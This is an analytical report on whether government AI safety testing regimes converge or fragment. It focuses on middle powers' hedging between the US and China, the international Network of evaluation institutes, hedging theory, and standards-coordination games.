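# Middle-power hedging and whether AI safety testing converges or fragments

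## What is being tested, by whom, and what would count as convergence

AI evaluation means testing an AI model or system for its capabilities, its risks and the strength of its safeguards. Companies test their own products, and since 2023 a number of governments have set up public bodies that also run tests. Most of those governments have no leading AI developer at home. The most advanced models come from the United States and China, and many of the states that depend on both powers hedge against an uncertain future by keeping ties with each and avoiding full commitment to either.

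These states have a stake in how the world tests AI. If governments test in compatible ways and trust one another's findings, a small country can rely on the work of others. If rival evaluation regimes form instead, it may have to pay for every test twice or side with one regime. An evaluation regime is the set of bodies, methods, standards and rules that determines how to test AI and whose results count.

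### One test, from task to report

Take a shop that puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot may invent a refund policy, a risk that the Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), gives as typical of customer service. Suppose that the shop really gives refunds for 30 days after purchase. (The shop and all its numbers are invented.)

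An evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and what it will measure, here how often the chatbot states the refund policy correctly. The evaluator then prepares test items, one of which describes a customer who bought a kettle six weeks ago and wants her money back. The evaluator stores a reference with this item, which can be an expected answer (no, because the 30-day refund period has passed) or a list of criteria (the reply must not promise a refund or name a different deadline). The chatbot replies that the shop refunds kettles for 90 days. A grader compares this reply with the reference and scores it zero. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule in a program, or a second language model that follows a written marking scheme. Evaluators who use a model as grader should check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

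One item is weak evidence, so the evaluator runs 200. If the chatbot gets 170 right, it scores 85%, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 90%, so a second evaluator's score of 82% would be consistent with the first. The evaluator reports the score with its uncertainty, the model version, the prompts, the settings and the scoring method, and keeps the full logs so that others can check the work. This summarizes the procedure in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators that the testing bodies of ten governments published together.

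These steps don't determine whether 85% is good enough. The Singapore institute points out that there is no universal pass mark. It suggests that evaluators name the failures they will not tolerate at all, and otherwise compare the system with its earlier version, similar products or human performance. Two governments can therefore accept the same number and still disagree about whether to allow the product.

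The chatbot is a system, meaning a product built around a model. Much of the research on evaluation concerns the models themselves, and governments tend to test them for graver risks, such as whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The steps are the same, but the work is harder in two ways. First, some test items are dangerous to publish, so Canada's institute recommends openness about purpose and method but "selective disclosure" of sensitive details, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Second, a government that wants to test a model before its launch needs the developer's permission, known as pre-release access.

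### The institutes and their Network

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI or develops the science of testing it, whatever its official name. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the French one is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Between them, the institutes test models, research better testing methods, write guidance and exchange findings with their foreign counterparts.

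Few AI safety institutes have the power to compel anyone. When the Centre for Future Generations compared the early institutes in 2024 in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers, because it also enforces the EU's AI Act. Funding also varied widely. The UK had initially put in more than £100 million and Canada had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024/25. Budgets have probably changed since, but an institute with less money can do less of its own testing and must rely more on others' results.

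The UK and the US announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. TIME reported that the institutes were meant to give each government the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories pledged to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. Interoperability here means that regulators or evaluators under one regime can compare another regime's test with their own, or use it directly.

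The International Network of AI Safety Institutes opened in San Francisco that November. It had ten members, and has the same ten now: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed at Seoul. Germany and Italy had, but they take part only through the EU, as Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted at the time. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The United States took the first chair. It hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance", in the words of a fact sheet from its National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce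 & U.S. Department of State Launch the International …*

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, while *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presents it as part of a trend. Both descriptions can be true, and the narrower mandate may have helped to hold the group together, since governments can agree on how to report uncertainty in measurements more easily than on which dangers deserve attention. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and published their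 first best-practice guide. They plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own.

Neither China nor India belongs to the Network. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist full Chinese membership, so they suggested associate status for China or observer status for individual Chinese research bodies. India's absence is harder to explain by rivalry. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the Network arranged to meet at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. India was still not on the list of members in July.

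### Which states count as middle powers

In this report, a middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Chatham House, a British research institute, uses nearly the same definition but adds that such countries aim to influence how the world develops, uses and governs AI.

Scholars of international relations dispute the label "middle power". They have applied it to Norway, Mexico, Turkey and Indonesia, and some add India, Germany and the UK, which makes it so broad that it means little. *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) argues for treating the term as a historical concept. The term became prominent in the mid-20th century and still carries assumptions from its history: that a middle power is international in its focus, works through multilateral bodies and behaves as a good citizen. This objection is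 strong against anyone who expects middle powers to favour cooperation simply because they are middle powers, but weaker against a definition based on capability alone, which leaves open how these states behave.

This report counts as middle powers the sixteen states that Chatham House lists: Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Like Chatham House, it also includes the EU as a bloc. It adds Australia and Kenya because they are members of the Network. Kenya's economic weight makes it a doubtful case, but its membership gives it a say in testing that many richer countries lack.

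Several of these states are close allies of the United States. They are included alongside hedging countries for two reasons. First, alliance does not remove dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) treats Europe, Japan and South Korea as exposed to decisions in both Washington and Beijing, because they rely on American processors, models and cloud services while cheap Chinese models remain important in many markets. Second, the allies allow a comparison. If Japan and the UK make the same testing choices as Singapore, hedging probably does not explain Singapore's choices.

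Agreement within the Network is mostly agreement among the United States and its allies, so it is limited evidence of how middle powers in general behave. Nine of the ten members are middle powers on this count, but six of those nine (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the UK) are US treaty allies. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam are not members.

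### Five layers on which regimes can converge or split

Governments can converge on one aspect of testing while diverging on another, so the evidence is easier to judge in five layers: vocabulary and aims, methods and tools, comparable results, mutual recognition, and access to models. These layers are this report's own and do not come from the Network or any treaty, and others might divide the evidence differently.

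The clearest sign of convergence on vocabulary and aims came in February 2026, when the Network published eight points of consensus, ranging from stating the objective before a test begins to considering how a model performs in different languages and cultures. On the same day, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI's participation is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British account of the same consensus document spoke of trust and confident adoption. The American motive does not change how anyone scores a test, but it could make the Network awkward for a government that wants good relations with Beijing.

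Methods and tools overlap more. The Network's July 2026 guide draws on an American draft standard and recommends two pieces of testing software, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore. In 2024, Adan and colleagues described two Chinese testing platforms: Fangsheng, which belongs to a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and OpenCompass, from the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The guide mentions neither. The omission is a fairly weak sign of fragmentation, because OpenCompass is widely used and different software can run the same test.

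Comparable results are a stricter standard, because two evaluators can follow the same advice and still get different numbers. In the Network's first joint testing exercise, completed in time for the 2024 launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of a single model, Llama 3.1 405B from the American company Meta. Testing it jointly was a step towards comparability, but the institutes found that small differences in method could affect the results. In the shop example, one evaluator might give the chatbot more time to reason, or word the customer's question differently, and report 91% where another reported 85%. Neither would have made a mistake, but a reader who saw only the two scores would draw the wrong conclusion.

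Mutual recognition is a still stronger form of convergence, in which one jurisdiction agrees to accept test results or certificates from another, so that a product that has passed in Singapore need not be tested again in Seoul. There is little evidence of convergence here. The 2024 mission statement included a plan to share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", and sharing is at least a precondition of acceptance. Twenty months later, the Network's *Best Practice* excluded the interpretation of results from its scope, and it has no clause under which one member accepts another's findings. The EU's own code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the other members have no say in whether a given test meets those requirements. None of this amounts to a refusal of foreign results, but using a common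 method does not yet bring a right to have one's results accepted.

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1, so an institute with enough computing power can test it without asking permission. To that extent, open weights give all governments similar access. Pre-release access to closed models depends on separate deals between a company and a government. CAISI has voluntary agreements of this kind with major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Adan and colleagues advised against extending such access to the whole Network because the information is too sensitive, companies prefer to choose whom they deal with, and the Network cannot pressure them.

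Events in June 2026 made the inequality plain. On 2 June President Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the US government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Ten days later his administration told the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Read literally, this instruction covered nearly every evaluator at nine of the Network's ten members. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the dates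 in Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In July the ten members published their common guide to testing.

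## What hedging means in international relations and how states practise it

Scholars of international relations have argued for some twenty years about how to define hedging more narrowly. Almost every country keeps ties with both the United States and China, so a definition that required only such ties would explain very little about any country's AI policy.

Scholars of international relations took the term "hedging" from finance, where an investor hedges by adding a holding that gains when the main one loses. It caught on in the 2000s because two older terms, balancing and bandwagoning, no longer fitted what smaller states did. A state balances when it resists a stronger state, by arming itself or by joining that state's rivals. It bandwagons when it accepts the stronger state's power and sides with it. Both terms suited the Cold War, when many governments faced fairly clear threats.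 Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, trace the change to the 1990s, when many governments no longer saw any great power as an explicit threat but worried about how the United States would use its dominance and how China would rise.

### Three accounts of hedging

Evelyn Goh gives the simplest account, in which hedging states "cultivate a middle position that forestalls or avoids having to choose one side". The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* describes this definition as one of the most widely used. Haacke (2019), in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, summarizes how Goh applied it in the mid-2000s to Southeast Asian governments, which engaged closely with China while helping to keep the United States in the region as a counterweight. Singapore and the Philippines placed more trust in Washington, Indonesia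 and Malaysia steered a middle course, and Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia had to plan around China. Goh added that Vietnam and Cambodia hedged because they had few other options, while Thailand and to some extent Singapore did so because they had leverage with both powers.

Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, compares hedging to buying insurance. A hedging state deliberately adopts policies that counteract each other. To profit from a rising power, it trades with that power despite political differences, draws it into regional institutions and defers to it on some issues. To protect itself against the same power, it spreads its economic ties, uses diplomacy to keep any one state from dominating the region, and builds up its forces and defence partnerships without naming an enemy. Kuik calls the first set of policies "returns-maximizing" options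 and the second "risk-contingency" options. The protective policies limit the state's losses if the relationship goes badly, but turn out to be unnecessary if it goes well. In *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), Kuik concludes that international conditions largely explain when a state starts or stops hedging, while domestic factors explain how it hedges.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper define hedging much more narrowly in *Reassessing hedging* (2015). They exclude anything that involves no trade-off in a state's security choices, which removes most trade and most diplomacy. They count only signalling that keeps both great powers unsure how far the state shares their security interests. The state turns down the security benefits of aligning with the United States and in return keeps its freedom of policy.

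### The objection that the word covers everything

These different definitions produce different lists of hedgers. Haacke compared several accounts of the same region. In one of them, a 2013 study, Chen and Yang infer hedging from the threat a government sees in China combined with the economic gains it expects. The table gives Haacke's reading of four accounts for five states.

| State | Goh | Kuik | Lim and Cooper | Chen and Yang |
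|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hedges | Hedges heavily | Hedges | Hedges |
| Malaysia | Hedges | Hedges lightly | Does not hedge | Hedges |
| Indonesia | Hedges | Hedges heavily | Hedges | Does not hedge |
| Vietnam | Moving towards hedging | Hedges heavily | Does not hedge | Does not hedge |
| Philippines | Undecided | Moving towards light hedging | Does not hedge | Does not hedge |

Only Singapore appears on every list of hedging states. Haacke blames much of the confusion over which states hedge on the habit of counting any mixed policy as hedging. Kuik's definition, for example, covers every combination of behaviour between pure balancing and pure bandwagoning, so he finds hedgers nearly everywhere. Haacke and Ciorciari add that under a loose enough definition, a state in open military resistance to a neighbour would still be hedging as long as the two kept trading.

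They reply with two distinctions. The first is between threats and risks. States balance against a threat, which comes from a state that appears to have both the intention and the means to do harm now, and hedge against a risk, which is a harm that may never arrive. The second is between hedging and diversification. A state diversifies when it seeks friendly ties with many partners to spread its risks. It hedges when it prepares a protective option against a particular risk, which gives hedging what they call a "more oppositional quality".

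Haacke uses three kinds of evidence to tell hedging from balancing: whether leaders describe a security problem as a risk or as a present threat, whether military improvements stay modest, and whether signals about future alignment stay ambiguous. By this standard, a government that works hard to make one great power its main fallback is not hedging.

These criteria are clearer than what they replace, but they have problems too. Governments rarely announce that they are hedging. Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, quotes Kuik's description of it as "a policy that is implemented without pronouncement", so official statements may be a poor guide. Scholars also disagree about whether allies can hedge. Korolev accepts that a formal ally of one great power can do so as long as the rivalry stays short of open confrontation, whereas Haacke's requirement of ambiguity would exclude most allies.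 This matters for AI testing because most of the middle powers in the Network are US treaty allies.

### A test for AI policy

A workable test for AI follows fairly directly from these definitions. An act counts as hedging if it meets three conditions:

- Cost: the government gives up money, access or goodwill. This comes from Lim and Cooper.
- Offset: the act pays off if another of the government's commitments goes wrong. This comes from Kuik's counteracting measures and from Haacke and Ciorciari's protective option.
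- Choice: the government could realistically have done something else.

Counting behaviour as hedging only when a state has a choice departs from Goh, who accepted that some states hedge because they must. Without this condition, however, an observer can't distinguish strategy from weakness.

Suppose a health ministry runs its services on an American AI model worth 100 units a year to it. If Washington cuts off access, the ministry gets nothing. For 15 units a year, it could keep an open-weight model ready on domestic computers as a fallback, which would provide a service worth 60. The ministry would then have 85 units in a normal year and 45 in a year without American access. If p is the probability of a cut-off, the fallback changes the expected value by −15(1 − p) + 45p, or 60p − 15, so it is worth buying on average once p exceeds 25%. A ministry that particularly fears a collapse of its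 services would buy it at a lower probability, as people do with fire insurance. The fallback meets the conditions for hedging because it has a cost, it offsets a specific loss, and the ministry could have chosen not to buy it.

If the ministry instead divides its work between two American companies, it is diversifying. It is safer if one of them goes bankrupt or doubles its price, but a single order from Washington could still stop both. A poorer ministry might use a free Chinese model because it can afford nothing else. From outside, its government seems to be positioning itself between the two powers, since it has Chinese technology and good relations with Washington, but it has not made a strategic choice.

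The same reasoning applies to testing. A safety institute in the Network might sign a joint-testing agreement with a Chinese laboratory, knowing that the Americans could respond by sharing less. That would be hedging, because the institute would be risking American cooperation to have a second partner if the Americans withdraw. If it joined one more research exchange among US allies, it would only be diversifying.

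Non-binding declarations are harder to classify. Suppose a government signs one declaration on AI safety sponsored by Washington and, a month later, another sponsored by Beijing. It was free to decline either. But signing committed it to almost nothing and offset no risk, because neither sponsor has promised to supply a model, a test result or anything else if the other lets the government down. Two such signatures are ordinary diplomacy rather than hedging. Kuik might still count them as hedging, since the attributes of hedging in his 2026 book, as listed in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Theorizing Hedging*, include "active neutrality" and "inclusive diversification".

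Signing Beijing's text as well would count as hedging if Washington had warned the government not to. The government would then lose goodwill in Washington but keep open a relationship that Washington wanted closed, which is close to what Lim and Cooper mean by an ambiguous signal. A list of signatories therefore can't establish hedging on its own. Researchers also need evidence of pressure, which governments seldom include in communiqués.

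### Hedging as a source of influence

Hedging in these accounts is mostly defensive. Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) that states between the two powers can also gain influence over how the world governs AI. Tran calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with real technical capacity and enough flexibility to work with both sides.

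Tran describes the world as a network in which trade, data cables, supply chains and standards bodies link states. The United States and China are the two biggest hubs and, unlike the Cold War blocs, they remain tied to each other and to almost every other state. Neither can easily ignore a state with dense ties to both. Tran attributes that state's influence to its position in the network, since it has no power to impose rules on others.

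The paper's more original claim is that the opacity of AI gives these states bargaining power. Even someone with full access to a large model's parameters may be unable to say why it produced a given output. Tran cites an image classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of snow in the background. Techniques for explaining such decisions are applied after the fact, and they can contradict one another about the same output. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as certification, audits and disclosure, much as drug regulators use clinical trials without knowing exactly how a medicine works. Authority then shifts towards whoever runs the procedures. Since Washington and Beijing can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, a third state that both find credible could certify systems and translate between the two sets of rules.

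Tran describes three strategies, each tied to a country. South Korea delays and hedges, putting off irreversible commitments while it negotiates exemptions from American chip controls. Singapore aligns selectively, choosing different partners for different tasks. India practises "normative intermediation", which means reframing the debate, for instance around development, so that others have to use its terms. Tran contrasts Singapore's approach with "defensive hedging strategies", although Singapore is the only state that every author in Haacke's comparison counts as a hedger. By the test above, South Korea's delay could count as hedging if waiting has a real downside, while India's strategy is better described as agenda-setting.

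The cases show that three governments kept working relations with several partners and were active in AI governance, but not that opacity gave them leverage. By Tran's account, South Korea's bargaining power comes from being the world's second-largest semiconductor producer, and it would have that power even if every AI model were fully transparent. The claim about certification is more relevant to AI testing, but the paper gives no example of the United States or China accepting a third state's certificate for the other's system. Such an example would support the argument more than any of the three country studies does.

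Tran acknowledges that the paper covers only three cases, uses the network as a way of thinking rather than something it measures, and offers no full causal theory. The paper also does not claim that the governments acted deliberately. Haacke treats hedging as a purposeful strategy, so the paper does not establish that their behaviour was hedging in that sense. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Tran cites South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI diffusion framework, a US rule from early 2025 that sorted countries by their access to advanced chips. The Trump administration has rescinded that rule, as the policy writer Anton Leicht notes in *The Awareness Gap*.

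Using opacity as a resource has a deeper difficulty, because a broker must be able to test a model in order to certify it. A respected middle power may well gain the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it (design authority). But the current holders of the computing power, data, funding and model access on which the test runs can keep control of them (infrastructure authority). If a developer or its government refuses access, the model is opaque to the broker too.

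### Four strategies, and whether governments see the need for one

Advice to governments uses "hedging" more loosely. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies. A state can specialize in one part of the AI supply chain until others cannot do without it, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can align with one superpower in exchange for access, as the United Arab Emirates did when it joined the American data-centre project Stargate. It can share sovereignty by pooling money, computing power and regulation with other states, as the EU has done most extensively. Or it can hedge by combining products from several foreign suppliers and building its own capacity where independence matters most. Chatham House considers Japan and Singapore suited to hedging.

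Each strategy offers a different kind of protection. Specialization deters suppliers from cutting off a partner they depend on, because they would also hurt themselves, but it takes large investment and a correct guess about which niche will matter. Sharing makes it harder to isolate any one member, provided the members trust each other. Alignment brings speed and access to the best technology but leaves the junior partner exposed if the superpower changes its mind. Chatham House says that "alignment is not a hedge". Its own hedging strategy is technically demanding, needs constant attention to avoid dependence on one supplier, and may arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels at once.

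Much of that strategy is diversification by the stricter standard. In the Japanese example, the government relies on American chips and cloud services, works with domestic telecoms firms and pays for Japanese-language models. These models could reduce the harm from an American cut-off, but the arrangement doesn't place Japan between the two powers in Goh's sense. The strategy's clearest hedge is the recommendation that governments reserve funds and negotiate alternative partnerships in advance, so that they can replace a supplier quickly. A close American ally can therefore hedge against a cut-off without hedging between the two powers.

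Chatham House also advises aligned states to keep enough technical capacity at home to monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems. On this view, one purpose of a national testing body is to help a government change suppliers, which is hard to do if it can't assess the alternatives.

Leicht doubts that most of these governments have a strategy. He argues that they underrate how fast AI is advancing and so misjudge what they stand to lose. His main evidence is the muted reaction to the diffusion framework. India's place in the second tier endangered any plan to expand its computing infrastructure, and the framework threatened joint European projects by putting EU members in different tiers. Yet Leicht saw no major response at the highest political levels. He makes an exception for the UAE, which recognized that it had money for chips and energy to run them, and bargained for a change in the rules.

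If Leicht is right, many apparent hedgers are inattentive. A government that has never considered losing access to American models has not insured itself against the loss, however many partners it has. He expects such governments to get into trouble. They might accept Chinese infrastructure on bad terms, try to obstruct AI progress through regulation or export controls, or lose jobs and tax revenue to foreign AI without gaining much from it.

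The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Governments that were silent in public may have lobbied in private, and a government that fully understood the danger but had nothing to bargain with would also have stayed quiet. Leicht was right about the direction of policy, though. He called controls on who may use frontier models remotely an obvious next step, while noting that the administration did not yet seem inclined to impose them. The United States imposed such controls in June 2026.

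Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot steer frontier development from outside, because a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. He advises them to focus on defences against misuse and on their own economic position. This is probably too pessimistic about testing, since a government can use test results to decide what to buy and how to protect itself, even if developers change nothing in response. But it is a fair warning against assuming that joining a testing network brings influence over the models.

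### When the good can disappear overnight

Classic hedging assumes that a state has time. Korolev compares five cases and finds that hedging failed in Georgia and Ukraine, worked in Malaysia and Vietnam, and partly worked in the Philippines. He explains the outcomes by how uncertain the great-power rivalry still was, whether the smaller state had a way to get protection, and how realistically its leaders judged both. As rivalry sharpens, the smaller state needs protection more and has less room to seek it. Leaders can also misread the danger. Before Russia invaded in 2008, Georgia's leaders believed that the Russian army was too backward for Russia to dare attack. These cases concern territory and war, so they are only an analogy for AI, but Leicht criticises unaware governments for essentially this kind of misjudgement.

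Access to a hosted AI model is unusually easy to lose, because the supplier runs the model on its own computers and can end the service with one decision. This weakens two of the methods described above, delay and ambiguity. A government that waits to see who wins may lose access before it has built a fallback. Ambiguity can backfire because a supplier worried about leaks to a rival has reason to favour customers whose loyalty is clear. Even clear loyalty does not guarantee access, since the American order of June 2026 made no exception for allies.

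A fallback can still work if it is ready before the cut-off and doesn't depend on the same power. Haacke and Ciorciari mention governments that hedge against energy shortages by stockpiling reserves and developing other sources. A downloaded open-weight model is a similar stockpile, because nobody can recall the copy. But the copy becomes outdated, and Tran cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed closed ones by five to twelve months. Running it also takes advanced chips, many of them subject to American export controls, so part of the fallback may fail for the same reason as the original. Some governments will have no adequate fallback to buy. Ciorciari made this point about security in *The variable effectiveness of hedging strategies* (2019), where he wrote that protection is sometimes unavailable "at any price".

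Losing access to a foreign AI model is harder to hedge against in safety testing than in ordinary use. A hospital that loses an American model can switch to a Chinese or domestic one and provide a somewhat worse service. But an evaluator who wants to know whether that American model would help someone make a biological weapon learns almost nothing from testing a different one. A testing institute can keep its staff, test items, earlier results and any open-weight models it has downloaded, but it cannot test a new closed model without access. It therefore needs either a guarantee that the supplier will honour under pressure or something the supplier cannot do without.

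## Why testing rules merge or split when some states join both sides

The United States and China also want the middle powers that depend on their models to adopt their testing rules. When foreign governments adopt a great power's rules, its companies meet familiar requirements abroad and its evaluators can interpret foreign results. Middle powers can offer or withhold adoption. How much leverage this gives them depends on whether the two great powers would rather share one set of rules or each keep their own.

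### A game in which both sides want to agree

Incompatible standards can be expensive even when each would work on its own. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft that NASA lost in September 1999, apparently because a contractor working in English units had failed to convert one set of figures into metric.

Game theorists call this a coordination problem. It is harder to solve when the parties prefer different solutions, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. That game is traditionally called the "battle of the sexes", and *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses it to model how companies choose technical standards. The table applies the same set-up to two great powers, with invented numbers. Power 1 prefers rules A and Power 2 prefers rules B. The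 first number in each cell is Power 1's payoff.

| | Power 2 uses rules A | Power 2 uses rules B |
|---|---|---|
| **Power 1 uses rules A** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Power 1 uses rules B** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

A common standard is worth 3 to each power, plus a bonus of 2 to the one whose standard is adopted. If both already use A, Power 2 would fall from 3 to 1 by going back to B, so it keeps A. The same holds for Power 1 if both use B. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both with a shared standard.

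The two powers compete for the bonus, which Farrell and Simcoe trace to existing investments, a head start in using the standard, and patents. A government with its own testing regime has similar reasons to defend it, because it has written test items, trained staff and perhaps passed laws that refer to its own thresholds. Each power can try to win by committing to its rules early, but if both commit, each gets 1.

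Both common standards are efficient, in the sense that neither power can gain from a change without the other losing, so better institutional design can't settle which one to choose. Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argues that power settles it. He found that states set up international regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where they had to coordinate and power was more evenly spread. Their relative bargaining strength largely decided the terms. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, no regime formed and the stronger states did as they pleased.

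AI testing involves both situations. Governments need one another to make scores comparable, but a state whose companies own the closed models can withhold them without anyone else's consent. Krasner's argument suggests that states will cooperate more on testing methods than on access to models.

Crooked Timber's *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024) draws on the political theorist Jack Knight to argue that arrangements emerging without central direction work best where people don't mind which outcome they get, or where differences in power are negligible. The United States, China and the states between them meet neither condition.

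The coordination game fits only some parts of testing. Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, separate coordination problems from prisoners' dilemmas, in which each party gains by breaking a deal that benefits them all. A common format for reporting scores needs little policing, because a government that departs from it mainly makes its own results harder to use. A shared minimum standard for how strict tests must be is closer to a prisoners' dilemma, since a government might attract developers with easy tests while other countries bear part of the risk.

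### When great powers keep their own rules

Separate rules often last in reality, although they never do in the table. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments with large domestic markets write the rules that others follow, and that agreement among them is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He says they fail to agree when changing their existing rules would be too burdensome at home. Suppose each power's payoff in the game above falls by 2.5 if it gives up its own rules. Each would then get only 0.5 from accepting the other's standard, less than the 1 it gets by staying apart, so it is rational for both to keep their own rules.

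Drezner's theory has four outcomes, which depend on whether the great powers agree and how other states respond. *Drezner muffs internet governance* (Internet Governance Project, 2007) sets them out clearly, although it disputes other parts of his work. If the great powers agree and other states don't strongly object, the rules become global. If the great powers agree but other states resist, the powers retreat to a smaller club and set the standard there. If the powers disagree and each has a cluster of allies, rival standards form. If they disagree and the remaining states are also widely divided, the result is a "sham" standard, a set of principles that nobody can enforce.

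Drezner uses genetically modified crops as an example of rival standards. The United States and the European Union regulated them differently, and farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups on each side had too much at stake to change their positions. Each power promoted its rules in friendly international bodies, and the rest of the world split between the two. *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (Drezner, 2005) describes the general pattern as competition for allies, which produces strong convergence "but at multiple nodes". *Law in a Fractured World* (2025), from the American Branch of the International Law Association, describes states with similar rules as forming "clubs", with "fences" where the rules differ.

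The theory needs some care when applied to AI. Drezner measured power by market size, so his great powers in 2007 were the United States and the EU. This report treats the EU as a middle power, but by his measure it can still make rules that foreign companies must follow. Jonathan Bach, reviewing *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the book in which Drezner develops the theory, notes that the theory rests on a few cases that were still unfolding. Bach also reports that Drezner expected agreement to become harder as China and India joined the great powers. By that reasoning, three large markets with different AI rules are less likely to settle on one standard than two were.

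### Who wins inside a shared body

Market size may matter less once everyone has agreed to use the same standards body. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the board that writes international accounting rules, along with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce about 85% of international product standards. They surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews. They report in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) that the winners were those who learned of new work early and presented a unified position.

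This explains why American interests usually prevailed in accounting and European interests in product standards, although the two economies were of similar weight in both fields. American institutions were well organized for finance but fragmented for products, and European ones were the reverse. In their earlier article, Mattli and Büthe call the fit between domestic and international institutions "institutional complementarity" and consider it largely accidental, since Europeans hadn't designed their national standards bodies to win at the ISO.

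For a middle power, this is the most encouraging finding in the literature on standards. It suggests that a government can gain influence by coordinating its companies, laboratories and officials before a committee meets, which costs far less than training a frontier model. But the evidence comes from private standards bodies in which states played little part. AI tests with national-security content involve governments directly, and a great power that loses in one body can take the matter elsewhere.

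*The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) defines a regime complex as a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. When their rules conflict, no agreed procedure determines which rule takes precedence. AI testing increasingly resembles this. For example, the Network's guide can't override the EU's code of practice. The Network mostly exchanges methods and claims no authority over anyone, so by the paper's definitions it is a network of regulators, which can form part of a regime complex.

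The lack of hierarchy allows forum shopping, or choosing the existing body most likely to give the preferred answer. A developer could advertise a pass under one regime and not mention a poor result under another. Governments can also move rule-making to a friendlier body or build a new one, as China did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States tried to undermine the bank, but it still pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year of operation.

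Researchers disagree about who benefits when international institutions overlap. Alter and Raustiala cite work by Drezner and others arguing that more venues help powerful states, which can threaten to leave any one and can afford lawyers and delegations for all of them. Other researchers find that complexity gives experts, international officials and non-state groups more ways to get around obstacles. Both can be true of middle powers, since a well-staffed government may exploit overlapping bodies that a poorer one can barely keep track of.

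### A state that may join both regimes

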